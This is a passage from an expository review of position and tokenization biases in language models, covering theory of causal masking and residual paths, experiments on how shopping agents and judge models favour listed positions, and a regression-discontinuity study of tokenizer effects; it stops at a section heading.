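Adding more layers at the same mixing weight removes the right-hand side of the U. After ten layers, the four shares are 0.87, 0.09, 0.02 and 0.01. With a mixing weight of 0.1 in each of the ten layers, the shares are 0.25, 0.16, 0.13 and 0.46, close to those after two layers. In both U-shaped cases the mixing weights add up to 1 over all the layers, and this total affects the shares more than the number of layers does.

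### Attention alone collapses onto the first token

Wu and colleagues proved what happens in a deep network without residual connections. The first token can attend only to itself, so influence that reaches it never leaves. Every later token gives the first one at least some small weight ε in each layer, so more influence arrives there every time. For every token j after the first, its influence on token i satisfies

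P_t(i, j) ≤ C(1 − (j − 1)ε)^t

where t grows with the number of layers and C is a constant below 1. The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as layers are added, so in the limit the first token has all the influence. In the example with uniform attention, its share is 0.52 after two layers, 0.92 after five and 0.997 after ten.

The theorem covers a stack of attention layers with one head each (real layers run several heads in parallel) and no positional encoding. It assumes that the query matrices, the key matrices and the product of the value matrices all stay bounded. These conditions keep ε above zero. When they hold, the result does not depend on what the text is about or what the network has learned.

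The bias towards early text also persists when the mask changes. If each token can see only a fixed number of preceding tokens, influence still concentrates on the first token, but more slowly. If all tokens can see a whole block of opening tokens, influence spreads over that block. Other researchers had already found "attention sinks" in the same places. These are tokens that attract heavy attention regardless of their meaning.

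A distance penalty works against the collapse. With ALiBi, Wu and colleagues show that, up to constant factors, the influence of a token x places back is

C(t + x, x) × e^(−mx)

for a network of t + 1 layers. The first factor counts routes and grows with distance, while the second is the penalty and shrinks. Their product peaks at about x = t / (e^m − 1). With m = 0.69 and two layers, the peak should lie one token back. Working the four-token example with that penalty and no residual connections gives shares of 0.18, 0.24, 0.29 and 0.28, as the formula predicts. With ten layers the peak would be nine tokens back. A penalty that favours the nearest token in every single layer can therefore leave a deep network drawing most on tokens some way back.

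To see whether trained networks behave this way, Wu and colleagues trained small attention networks to find the label of an item in a list of eight labelled items. The correct item was equally likely to be in any position. They then put the same item in two places, gave only one copy the correct label, and compared accuracy when the copies swapped places. Deeper networks favoured the earlier place more strongly, with or without positional encodings. The ALiBi-style penalty reduced this bias more than RoPE did.

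These networks showed a U-shape only if they had positional encodings and were trained on data that put the answer at the first or last position. Training on evenly placed answers did not produce one. In this setting, the architecture alone produced primacy, but recency also depended on the training data.

### What the residual path changes

Deep pretrained language models do not collapse onto the first token, and Wu and colleagues listed this mismatch as an open problem. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, resolve it by letting the residual path have a different strength in each layer. The influence after T layers is

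P = R_T × … × R_1, with R_t = (1 − λ_t)I + λ_t A_t

Setting every λ_t to 1 recovers the theory without residual connections, and an older method sets every λ_t to ½. Herasimchyk and colleagues instead estimate it from the sizes of the vectors as text passes through the model:

λ_t = (‖X_t‖ + ‖Attn(X_{t−1})‖ − ‖X_{t−1}‖) / (2‖X_t‖)

If the attention layer adds nothing, λ_t is 0. If its output is as large as the vectors it is added to, λ_t is ½.

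They then prove that three factors shift influence between earlier and later tokens. The causal mask shifts it towards earlier tokens with every added layer. A stronger residual path, meaning a smaller λ_t, shifts it towards later tokens, as does a positional encoding that favours nearby tokens. The proofs assume that a later token never puts more attention weight on any opening stretch of the text than an earlier token does. This was almost exactly true of the ALiBi models they checked. In RoPE models it failed in about 0.42% of comparisons, by small amounts.

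In an infinitely deep network, later tokens keep some influence if the sum of the λ_t is finite, but all influence collapses onto the first token if the sum is infinite. A constant λ therefore leads to collapse however small it is, given enough layers. This result requires boundedness conditions similar to those of Wu and colleagues, and it cannot by itself determine the shape of influence across token positions in a real model, which has finitely many layers.

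Herasimchyk and colleagues compared the predictions with measurements from ten real models, with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters, on three collections of text, giving 30 settings. They measured influence by computing how quickly the probability of the predicted next token changes when one input token's vector changes slightly. They then compared the predicted and measured profiles by Wasserstein distance, the average distance that influence would have to move to turn one profile into the other, as a fraction of the prompt's length. As a check, they repeated the influence measurement by replacing each token's vector with zeros.

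| Strength of the residual path | Distance from gradient measure, 30 settings | Distance from blanking out tokens, 10 models |
|---|---|---|
| None (λ = 1) | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Fixed (λ = ½) | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Estimated layer by layer | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Fixed mixing performs only slightly better than leaving out the residual path, for the same reason that the four-token example collapsed after ten layers. The two measures of influence differ by 0.06 on average, so an error of 0.09 leaves little room for improvement.

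The result is most informative for the ALiBi models, because Herasimchyk and colleagues set all the content scores to zero, leaving only the mask, the fixed slopes and the estimated mixing. The prediction was still within 0.02 to 0.05 of the measurement for Falcon-RW 7B, though the fit was looser for MPT-7B, at 0.11 to 0.19. They could not do the same with RoPE, which rotates the content vectors, so they averaged each token's contributions to attention over real text. Those averages include whatever the model has learned about which tokens to attend to.

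With prompts of 2,048 tokens, estimated mixing still fit best in every model, but it was only slightly better than fixed mixing in some of the shallower ones. In the 30-layer BLOOM 7B, the distance was 0.14 for estimated mixing and 0.15 for fixed mixing. In Qwen2.5 7B, which uses RoPE, the distances were 0.05 and 0.55.

An intervention gives stronger evidence that the residual path is a cause. In six models, the researchers multiplied the output of every attention layer by 0.8 or 1.2. They had predicted from each unmodified model how the influence of the first 26 and last 26 tokens would change. All 24 predictions had the right sign, although four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The changes were generally smaller than predicted. For example, weakening attention in BLOOM 7B reduced the first 26 tokens' share of the influence by 0.74 percentage points, compared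 with the predicted 1.21.

None of this makes a U-shape inevitable. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a three-token counterexample in which the last token attends almost entirely to the middle one, and the middle one almost entirely to itself. The example meets their assumption about attention, yet the middle token gets 84% of the influence. Huan and Yuan (2026) similarly conclude in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* that neither the causal mask nor the residual path forces a U-shape on its own.

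### A U-shape before training

In a network with random weights, queries and keys are unrelated, so their scores are close to zero and each token spreads its attention almost evenly over the tokens available to it. The four-token example is therefore a small model of an untrained transformer. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) works out the same calculation for any number of tokens and layers.

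In a long text, let x be a token's position as a fraction of the length, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Without residual connections, the density of influence after H layers is

ρ(x) = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H − 1)!

For a single layer this is 1 everywhere, so no position has an advantage. For two layers it is ln(1/x), which is 2.30 a tenth of the way through the text, 0.69 at the midpoint and 0.11 at nine tenths. With residual connections, and attention given the same weight α in every layer, it becomes

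ρ(x) = (1 − α)^H δ(1 − x) + Σ_r C(H, r) α^r (1 − α)^(H−r) (ln(1/x))^(r−1) / (r − 1)!

The sum runs from r = 1 to H, where r is the number of layers in which influence passes through attention. The first term, a spike at the last token, represents influence that skips attention in every layer. The calculation leaves out normalization and the small fully connected networks between attention layers, since these act on each token separately. It also assumes that the vectors are long enough for the random scores to be negligible.

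Chowdhury describes the middle of the text as a factorial "dead zone". This description fits the first formula, which gives a density below 10⁻²⁶ at the midpoint for 24 layers. The second formula gives a much less extreme result because some influence passes through attention only once or twice. In the untrained network that Chowdhury measured, the peak was only about 100 times as high as the trough.

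That network was Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model with 24 layers, set to random weights and run on texts of 2,048 tokens. Chowdhury measured how strongly the sum of the network's output scores responded to each input vector. The measured and predicted profiles had a rank correlation of 0.99 and a Wasserstein distance of 0.02. Removing RoPE made almost no difference, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between the profiles with and without it. The theory predicts this, because random vectors have no preferred direction and rotating them leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. Two untrained GPT-2 models, with 12 and 24 layers, also had U-shaped profiles, though this argument does not cover their method of encoding position.

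The 0.99 rank correlation is weaker evidence for a U-shape than it seems. Under uniform attention, predicted influence falls with each token until the last one, whatever the value of α. A rank correlation compares only how the 2,048 positions are ordered by influence, so it confirms the steady decline but hardly tests the spike at the end. The Wasserstein distance also accounts for the size of the influence.

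The spike also covers only the final token. As in the four-token example, the tokens just before it have the least influence of all, so the untrained shape favours early text and the final token but not recent text in general. In the later version of their paper, Herasimchyk and colleagues treat Chowdhury's model as a special case of their own. They note that it gives a declining curve with a single raised point, whereas trained models have broad U-shapes, and that the raised point fades as layers are added. With 24 layers, its share is 8% if α is 0.1 and less than one in ten million if α is ½.

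### What training adds

Chowdhury criticizes the theory of Herasimchyk and colleagues as partly circular because it uses mixing strengths measured in fully trained networks. A theory that relies on these measurements can't show that the bias existed before training. In the later version of their paper, Herasimchyk and colleagues still measure the mixing in pretrained models, but they emphasize that they estimate it only from the sizes of vectors, never from the influence profile that the theory has to predict. This answers the charge that the theory assumes its own conclusion, but it leaves open how much of the mixing comes from training.

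The mask, the presence of a residual path and the slopes of ALiBi are architectural because designers fix them before training. The values of λ_t depend on trained weights, and RoPE's effect depends on the model's learned queries and keys. The better-fitting theory therefore describes the combined effects of architecture and training.

Chowdhury compared the untrained Qwen2-0.5B with its pretrained counterpart on 200 texts. In the pretrained network, the raised end covered the last 10% to 15% of the text instead of a single token. Sharp local peaks also appeared. When Chowdhury joined unrelated 300-token excerpts without any separator, the peaks fell at the joins, so the network had learned to respond to a change of subject. The valley was also deeper, with the peak about 1,000 times as high as the trough, compared with 100 times in the untrained network.

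In a separate run, Chowdhury trained a fresh copy for 100 steps, measuring it at each step. Local peaks appeared within about 50 steps, and the valley deepened relative to the last token.

Chowdhury interprets this as training failing to overcome a bias built into the architecture. But the valley grows ten times deeper, which suggests that training also adds to the bias. Recent words are often the best guide to the next one, so learning to predict text could teach a network to rely on them. A rival account attributes the U-shape to the demands of the training tasks. The measurements on untrained networks establish an architectural cause for primacy and for the special status of the last token, but not for the broad recency of trained models. The results with ALiBi suggest that a distance penalty can contribute to that recency.

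### From influence to preference

All of these measurements concern the size of a token's effect, without its direction. If a small change to the first option in a list greatly alters the output, the change may make that option more likely or less likely. Suppose a model rates two options as x₁ and x₂, in the order in which they appear, and gives the first rating three times as much weight. The log-odds of choosing the first option are then

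3x₁ − x₂

If both options are good, with ratings of 1, the log-odds are 2 and the model picks the first 88% of the time. If both are bad, with ratings of −1, the log-odds are −2 and it picks the second 88% of the time. The first position has more influence in both cases, but its effect on the choice changes sign. A similar effect might explain why the position term that Buchanan and Foster measured for Qwen 3 8B was positive on one set of portfolio pairs and negative on another.

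Neither theory is presented as a way to predict choices. Chowdhury does not claim that the measured influence tracks how accurately a model retrieves information, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to performance for future work. Their measurements also come from models predicting the next word in ordinary text, not from prompts that offer options.

Performance tests suggest only a loose link between a model's architectural position bias and its accuracy. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the same models two kinds of task. When the answer was in one of 20 documents, most models did best if that document came first or last. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy was generally highest when the correct answer came first, but there was no similar advantage for the last position. A single architectural profile cannot explain both patterns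 unless its effect also depends on the task. However, the options were always labelled A to D in order, so part of the multiple-choice advantage may come from the label A rather than the first position.

*Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) compared where two models directed their attention with what they chose from lists of 80 options. Llama-3.1-8B spread its attention fairly evenly over the list, while Phi-4-mini attended much more to the later options. Both still chose mostly early options, even when the researchers numbered the list in reverse. This does not contradict the theories, because attention weights are a cruder measure than influence through all the layers, but it does mean that a map of a model's attention is a poor guide to which option the model will pick.

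*Bias by Necessity* (2026) makes the stronger claim that primacy and dependence on order are mathematically necessary under causal masking. That may hold for influence within a single pass through the network, at least under assumptions like those of Wu and colleagues. But Li and colleagues found that position made almost no difference to accuracy when DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering, even though the model still generates each token from the text before it. This may be because the reasoning repeats the relevant information near the end of the text, so the model can use it in the final answer wherever it first appeared.

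## Position effects when language models choose

Researchers also measure position effects in models' choices, because a token's influence on the output does not reveal which option a model will pick. Simulated shopping suits this well because the products on a store page have an order and the researcher controls everything on the page. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store called ACES and had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash buy from it.

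### Eight products on a page

Each page showed eight products of one kind, such as toothpaste or washing machines, in two rows of four. The agent received a screenshot and a request to buy something that would suit a typical person. It explained its reasons before choosing. For each of eight categories, the researchers generated 500 random scenarios by shuffling the products, varying the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and giving some products a tag such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". Because the positions were random, product quality can't explain an advantage for one position over another. Label effects can't explain it either, because the prompt didn't assign letters or numbers to the products.

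Allouah and colleagues then fitted a conditional logit with separate terms for the row, the column, the tags, the price, the ratings and the product itself. The column terms below are relative to the fourth column:

| Model | Top row over bottom row, log-odds | Same, as odds | First column | Second column | Third column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.224 | 3.4 | −0.30 | +0.56 | +0.42 |
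| GPT-4.1 | 1.045 | 2.8 | +1.12 | +0.02 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.344 | 1.4 | −0.26 | −0.74 | +0.16 |

All three models favoured the top row, but only GPT-4.1 favoured the top left, where a reader of English would start. If all eight products were identical, a model with no position bias would pick each one 12.5% of the time. The fitted terms imply that GPT-4.1 would pick the top-left product 37% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 would pick the second product in the top row 27% of the time and the bottom-right product 4.5% of the time.

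The same model gives position a price. For Claude Sonnet 4, the logarithm of the price has a coefficient of −1.623, so a move to the top row offsets a price increase by a factor of

exp(1.224 / 1.623) = 2.13

A seller could more than double the price without losing sales. The corresponding increase is 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The larger figures are partly extrapolated, because about two thirds of the altered prices were between 26% below and 35% above the original.

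### Text-only lists and instructions to ignore position

To check whether the row effect came from the way these models process screenshots, Allouah and colleagues sent the same products as a structured text list without images. Position still mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the first place over the last by 2.01 in log-odds, or 7.5 to one, and the advantage shrank steadily down the list. GPT-4.1 favoured the first place by 1.08 (2.9 to one), with smaller peaks at the third and fifth places. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third place most, by 0.68 (2.0 to one). However, the agent had to answer with the product's number in the list, so a bias towards answering "1" could explain part of the Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 results.

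The researchers also tried telling the agents not to let position influence them. In a further version, they added that the user was price-sensitive. These are the log-odds for the top row in the screenshot version, all measured in September 2025:

| Model | Original prompt | Told to ignore position | Also told the user is price-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.250 | 1.039 | 0.602 |
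| GPT-4.1 | 1.076 | 0.977 | 0.616 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.659 | 0.420 | −0.206 |

The instruction left most of the position effect in place. Allouah and colleagues report no significant change for Claude Sonnet 4. But based on their standard errors, its drop of 0.21 is more than three times what chance would typically produce, so the instruction probably helped a little.

Giving the agent a clear goal helped more. Claude Sonnet 4's top-row coefficient fell by half and its price coefficient more than tripled, so a place in the top row now offset a price increase of only about 11%. In the text version, GPT-4.1 no longer showed a significant preference for the first position.

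### A model update that changed the preferred row

The first experiments used a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google replaced it with the official release during the study, so the researchers repeated part of the work. The top-row term went from −0.071 to +0.586. This reversed the preferred row, though the preview had favoured the bottom row only very slightly (odds of 0.93). Both versions disfavoured the first two columns. The official release then shifted again under the same name, from 0.344 in August to 0.659 in September, while the other two models hardly changed.

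If a model's architecture alone (its layers, their connections and the input encoding) determined which row it favours, two versions with the same architecture should favour the same row. If the preview and the release do share an architecture, the change must have another cause, most obviously further training.

But the experiment cannot show what Google changed. The update may have altered the network's design or how the system resizes and divides an image before the network receives it, and either change would leave an architectural cause possible. Google could also have changed hidden instructions that accompany the user's prompt. Architecture and training could also both contribute, with the architecture giving some positions more influence and training determining whether that influence helps or harms the product there.

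Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to choose portfolios according to a set attitude to risk. One version chose the first option 57.3% of the time. They penalized another version whenever it treated two identical portfolios differently or failed to reverse its answer when the portfolios swapped places, and it chose the first option 49.9% of the time. Both versions had the same layers and tokenizer, so this architecture doesn't make a position effect unavoidable, at least in choices between portfolios.

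### Models released in 2026

Newer models still show position effects. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,858 pairs of experiment designs. Each pair contained a design from a published machine-learning paper and a copy of it with a planted flaw. The models saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the sounder design. Claude Opus 5 was right in both orders for 77.9% of the pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right answer about 66% of the time, but was right in both orders for only 43% of the pairs.

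The gap shows how often position determined the answer. A model that is right in exactly one order has chosen the same position twice. Such a pair adds half a point to the first score and nothing to the second, so Opus 4.6 did this in about

2 × (66% − 43%) = 46%

of the pairs. When models were right in only one order, it was usually the order with the sound design first. These rates probably overstate the effect in ordinary use, because the researchers had removed pairs that some models solved in both orders.

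Other recent results vary widely. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models comparing summaries chose the same position in both orders for 24% to 53% of pairs. Shopping agents in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) took the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% of the trials where the selling cues under test had little effect. Lin and colleagues found that models' choices shifted further towards the start of a list as the number of options grew.

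*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), by contrast, found little position bias in most of the language models it tested when agents chose songs from randomly ordered lists. People showed far more. Position bias measured on one task is therefore a poor predictor of position bias on another, even for the same kind of model.

### Do order effects express indifference?

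The appendix of *Utility Engineering* proposes that order effects are a learned way to express indifference. A model that must answer "A" or "B" has no option for indifference, so it may have learned to give the same letter every time it has no preference. GPT-4o tended to answer "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", on pairs where neither outcome clearly won. If this account is right, order effects are not evidence against the preferences a model has on other pairs, because they occur only where it has none.

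The main evidence is that scores fitted to choices averaged over both orders of the options predicted held-out choices markedly better than scores fitted without averaging. Averaging turns a pair on which the model always answers "A" into an even split. Order effects also became rarer as models grew larger.

The paper also gives an example from GPT-4o. When offered $3,000 or a car, the model answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Its answers therefore depended on what was offered, and it kept to one letter only at the intermediate sum.

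### The same evidence under a fixed bias

All of this would also happen if position added a constant to the log-odds. *DIAL* (2026) makes this assumption when it corrects language models that judge pairs of answers, giving each judge one constant on top of the Bradley–Terry scores. If the constant is 1.2, about the size of the top-row term for Claude Sonnet 4, an option that the model would otherwise choose 50% of the time rises to 77%. One that it would otherwise choose 98.2% of the time rises only to 99.5%. The bias adds 1.2 to the log-odds in both cases, but it seems to vanish when measured in probabilities if the model has a strong preference.

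The same constant reproduces the example with the car. Let c be the log-odds of choosing the money when the letters have no effect, and let the letter A add 1.2 to whichever option carries it. With invented values for c:

| Money offered | c | Log-odds of money as option A | Log-odds of money as option B | More probable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | −3.0 | −1.8 | −4.2 | The car both times |
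| $3,000 | +0.2 | +1.4 | −1.0 | "A" both times |
| $10,000 | +3.0 | +4.2 | +1.8 | The money both times |

This imaginary model is not indifferent at $3,000, since it slightly prefers the money, and it has no special response for cases of indifference.

The improvement in prediction doesn't distinguish between the accounts either, because both lead to better predictions. With a fixed bias, the average over the two orders is exactly 50% when c is zero and rises as c rises, so averaging ranks the outcomes correctly, which answers from a single presentation may not do.

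The effect of scale on position bias is hard to interpret, because a model's final choice depends on the size of the bias relative to the strength of its preferences. Buchanan and Foster estimated both for two Llama 3.1 models. From the 8-billion-parameter model to the 70-billion one, the position term rose from 0.17 to 0.59 in log-odds, while the effect of one percentage point of expected return, holding the risk term fixed, rose from 0.039 to 0.162. The bias therefore more than tripled in log-odds but shrank from the equivalent of about 4.5 percentage points of return to 3.6. A larger model can look less biased merely because it responds more strongly to the content.

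To tell the accounts apart, a researcher has to compute the position term in log-odds for each pair and check whether it depends on c. Under a fixed bias, the term is the same for every pair. Under the indifference account, it is large when c is near zero and almost zero when c is large.

This is hard with models that return only text. Telling 98.2% from 99.5% takes about 600 answers at each setting. Even when a company reports probabilities, many are near 0% or 100%. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) asked GPT-6 Luna which party was further to the right in each of 347,801 pairs of European parties, and 74% of its probabilities were below 1% or above 99%. Open-weight models avoid this problem because researchers can read the scores directly.

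### What the log-odds show

Buchanan and Foster did this in July 2026 with the portfolio choices described earlier. They put twelve models through six tests of consistent choice. The tests asked whether a model:

- keeps to the listed options
- treats identical options alike
- prefers an option that is better in every respect
- avoids cycles
- changes its preference gradually as an option improves
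- ignores an added option that is worse than the others

Every model passed the third test perfectly and did well on the fifth. The models did poorly on the tests of identical options and irrelevant additions. With identical options, nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, on a scale where 1 means an even split and 0 means that all the probability goes to one label.

Position decided more choices as the portfolios came closer in value, but a constant position bias would also produce this pattern. The average effect of the content fell from 6.1 log-odds in the clearest set of pairs to 4.2 in the middle set and 1.8 in the closest. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that position bias is similarly concentrated in close calls when models grade answers, which a constant bias could also explain. Buchanan and Foster state in their main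 text that position bias appears only when the portfolios are exactly the same, but in their appendix position decided 14% of choices that traded return against risk.

Their log-odds are more informative. They sorted pairs of portfolios by how hard the choice should be, divided them into thirds and compared the average position term in each third. In Llama 3.1 70B, the largest and smallest averages differed by only 0.07, compared with an overall term of 0.56, so a constant position term describes this model well. In Gemma 2 9B, they differed by 0.90, which is more than the overall term of 0.79.

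The test with identical portfolios allows a sharper comparison. A score of R for a single pair corresponds to a position term of

ln(2/R − 1)

Buchanan and Foster report R averaged over 170 pairs. Because of the curve's shape, putting that average into the formula gives a minimum for the average size of the term. Ignoring direction, the results for the seven open-weight models are:

| Model | Average term, different portfolios | Minimum average term, identical portfolios |
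|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.72 | 10.6 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.60 | 7.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.99 | 4.9 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.36 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.56 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.79 | 0.4 |

The first five models clearly do not have a constant bias, since position has three to fifteen times as much effect when the two portfolios are the same. Effects in opposite directions may partly cancel in the middle column, but the standard errors that Buchanan and Foster report are too small for this to explain the largest gaps. The letter A likewise had a larger effect on ShelfSight's blank packs than on its pictures of products. This favours the indifference account, or at least its claim that position determines the choice when a model has no other basis for choosing.

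However, the very large position terms seem to arise when the descriptions match, not whenever the model values two options equally. Some of the portfolio pairs differed but had equal value under the model's own fitted preferences. If indifference triggered the large terms, position should have decided nearly all of these choices, because the content effect averaged only 1.8 across the models. Instead, position decided 39% of them in Qwen 3 14B and 36% in Gemma 4 31B.

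A test in ACES gives similar evidence. Eight listings were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. The effects fitted to the ordinary pages imply that Claude Sonnet 4 would miss the better listing about 80% of the time, because an extra 0.1 stars adds only 0.49 to the log-odds of being chosen, while being in the top row adds 1.22. The model missed it only 28.7% of the time, so it usually chose by rating even when the difference was small.

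A model can also choose by position when it has a good reason to choose otherwise. Ebadian and colleagues examined the pairs on which a model was right in only one order, and had another model check the explanation the first gave for its right answer. Claude Opus 4.6 had identified the planted flaw in 92.0% of these cases. It still chose the flawed design when the order was reversed, which is hard to describe as indifference between the two designs.

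Ebadian and colleagues suggest that reading the flawed design first may distort how a model judges the sound one. Even on pairs that models judged correctly in both orders, several models reasoned for longer and reported less confidence when the sound design came second.

The log-odds evidence therefore favours a tie-breaker over a constant bonus in most of the models that Buchanan and Foster could examine. It gives less support to the rest of the claim in *Utility Engineering*. No experiment here shows that models learned to use position to convey indifference, and Tampered ML suggests that order can also change a judgement a model can make. The portfolio results come from single-token answers by open-weight models, so they may not apply to agents that reason at length.

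### Reading a claim based on one order

When a study shows the options in only one order, the measured preference combines the effect of their content with an unknown position effect. If a model chose the first-listed option 77% of the time, a position effect of 1.2 log-odds could produce the whole result. A figure of 98% is safer evidence of a preference, because removing 1.2 log-odds still leaves 94%, and removing 2.01, Claude Sonnet 4's first-place advantage in the text lists, leaves 87%. But if the two options read almost alike, even 98% may come from position.

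Position bias can favor either option, so a reader can't correct a measured preference by assuming that models favor the first. In the experiments that Żatuchin re-analysed, models chose the first option 10.9% of the time in one run and 92.3% in another. Excluding the items where position determined the choice changed the measured preference by 14.5 percentage points on average and by 42.4 at most. An apparent difference in preference between two models, or between two versions of one model, could also be a difference in position bias.

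Averaging over both orders removes most of the position effect, but an even split remains ambiguous. *A Cue's Hidden Price* points out that an agent that always buys the first product also gives each product a share of one half. Readers therefore need the results for each order separately. Without them, a reader can provisionally accept a nearly unanimous choice between clearly different options, but a weaker preference should be retested with the order reversed before it counts as evidence of what the model prefers.

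## How tokenization shifts what a model picks

Two options can differ in how many tokens the model needs to write them, even after an experimenter has balanced their order and labels. A model might favour a common word over a rare one partly because its tokenizer stores the common word as a single token. In one small model, having a single token for a string made the string more than 17 times as probable. There is much less evidence on whether such effects change what a trained agent pursues.

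### Building a vocabulary merge by merge

Byte-pair encoding repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text. Suppose the sample contains "tea" six times, "team" three times and "ream" twice. The vocabulary starts with the letters a, e, m, r and t, and the first three merges are:

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token | "team" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + a | 11 | ea | t, ea, m |
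| 2 | t + ea | 9 | tea | tea, m |
| 3 | tea + m | 3 | team | team |

To tokenize new text, the algorithm applies the same merges in the same order. "Meat" becomes "m", "ea" and "t" because no merge joins "ea" to a following "t".

The word "team" takes two tokens if the designer stops after two merges, and one if the designer stops after three. Its frequency is the same in both cases, and only the chosen vocabulary size differs.

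Designers also set rules about which characters can merge. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) explains that most tokenizers do not merge across spaces, so "New York" cannot become one token. Some tokenizers group digits in threes, and others split every number into single digits.

### One term or a product

If "team" is one token, its probability after some text c is a single term, P(team | c). If it is two tokens, its probability is a product:

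P(tea | c) × P(m | c, tea)

Splitting a word into several tokens does not necessarily lower its probability. Suppose the next word is "team" 3% of the time and "tea" 6% of the time. A well-trained model with a token for "team" gives it a probability of 0.03. A well-trained model without one gives the token "tea" 0.09, since both words start with it, and then gives "m" one third. The product of the two is again 0.03.

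The tokenizer can affect which answer a model gives, because models generate text token by token. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 40% to the answer 20, 32% to 17 and 28% to 15. If each number is one token and the model always takes the most probable token, it answers 20. If each digit is a token, it starts with "1", which has a combined probability of 60%, and answers 17. Sampling in proportion to the probabilities avoids this, but sampling at a low temperature, which sharpens the distribution, does not, because temperature acts on each token separately (Ansari, 2026, *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*).

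### A natural experiment at the vocabulary cutoff

Real models are not perfect predictors, so a string's probability may depend on its tokens. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, define this as a causal effect. For a string v, it is

ψ_v = Y₁(v) − Y₀(v)

Y₁ is the average log-probability the model gives the string when the vocabulary has a token for it. Y₀ is the average it would have given if the vocabulary had no such token. Each model has only one tokenizer, so researchers can observe only one of the two values.

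The effect of tokenization on a model's choices is hard to isolate. A vocabulary might include "hello" but not "appoggiatura", but comparing the model's predictions for the two words doesn't isolate the effect, because "hello" is far more common in training data and would be predicted better under any tokenizer. Comparing the token "hello" with the pair "he" and "llo" inside one model doesn't work because only one of these versions appeared in training. Training a new model for each possible vocabulary would cost too much, and would estimate an average over training runs instead of the effect in a particular model.

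Lesci and colleagues instead used regression discontinuity, a method that dates from 1960. Byte-pair encoding adds tokens one at a time, which ranks them. With a cutoff at 32,000, the token ranked 31,990th gets in and the one ranked 32,010th does not, although the two strings are about equally common. A sudden jump in predictions at the cutoff must therefore come from the tokenizer, provided that predictions would otherwise change smoothly with rank. The researchers fitted

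Y = α + βk/1000 + ψW + error

where k is the rank and W is 1 for strings with their own token and 0 for the rest. The slope β captures the gradual change with rank, and ψ is the jump.

Published models rarely come with a list of the tokens that just missed the cutoff. Lesci and colleagues therefore built a ranked list of 320,000 tokens, cut it at about 8,000, 32,000 or 128,000, and trained their own models. They fitted the equation to a window of 5,000 strings around each cutoff.

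In a model with 57 million parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000, strings with their own token had an average log-probability of −7.72, compared with an estimated −10.60 without the token. These correspond to typical probabilities of about 1 in 2,250 and 1 in 40,000, a gap of 2.88 nats (units of natural logarithm). With WordPiece, another method of building vocabularies, the gap was 2.51 nats, a factor of about 12 in probability. The gap was about 1 nat, a factor of 2.7, in a model with 850 million parameters and similar in one with 340 million, so the bias may not keep shrinking as models grow.

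The gap was also smaller with the 8,000-token vocabulary. Strings near that cutoff are more common, so the model is trained on them more often and learns to predict them better even when they are split into pieces. The estimates were unstable with windows of fewer than 500 strings but stabilized with at least 1,000 strings on each side of the cutoff.

### Why the training data do not reward this bias

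Lesci and colleagues proved that the effect is zero in a perfect model. The tokenizer turns each string into exactly one token sequence, so the string's correct probability is the same under every tokenizer, as with "team" above.

Before training, tokenization strongly favors strings with fewer tokens. If an untrained model gives every token in a vocabulary of size V the same probability, a one-token string has a probability of about 1/V and a two-token string about 1/V². The gap in log probability is ln V, or about 10.4 nats for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

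Training therefore starts with a large gap in favor of one-token strings, while the true distribution has no such gap. The training objective, next-token prediction, gives its best score to the true distribution, so closing the gap would improve the model's score. The gap remains because learning is incomplete, whether for lack of data, capacity or training time.

More training did not close the gap, however. In the smallest model, it narrowed sharply in the first 2,000 of 50,000 steps and then slowly widened. Perhaps the model kept improving on both kinds of string, but faster on those with their own token.

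Lesci and colleagues averaged over places where the string actually occurs, so the factor of 17 means that the model predicts the string better in those places. It doesn't measure preference, and the model might not choose that string over an equally suitable alternative. The estimate applies most directly to strings near the cutoff, which are fairly rare, but the trend with rank was almost flat, so it may hold more widely. Common words such as "tea" and "coffee" usually have one token each, so this bias would favour neither.

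### Picking a number from 1 to 30

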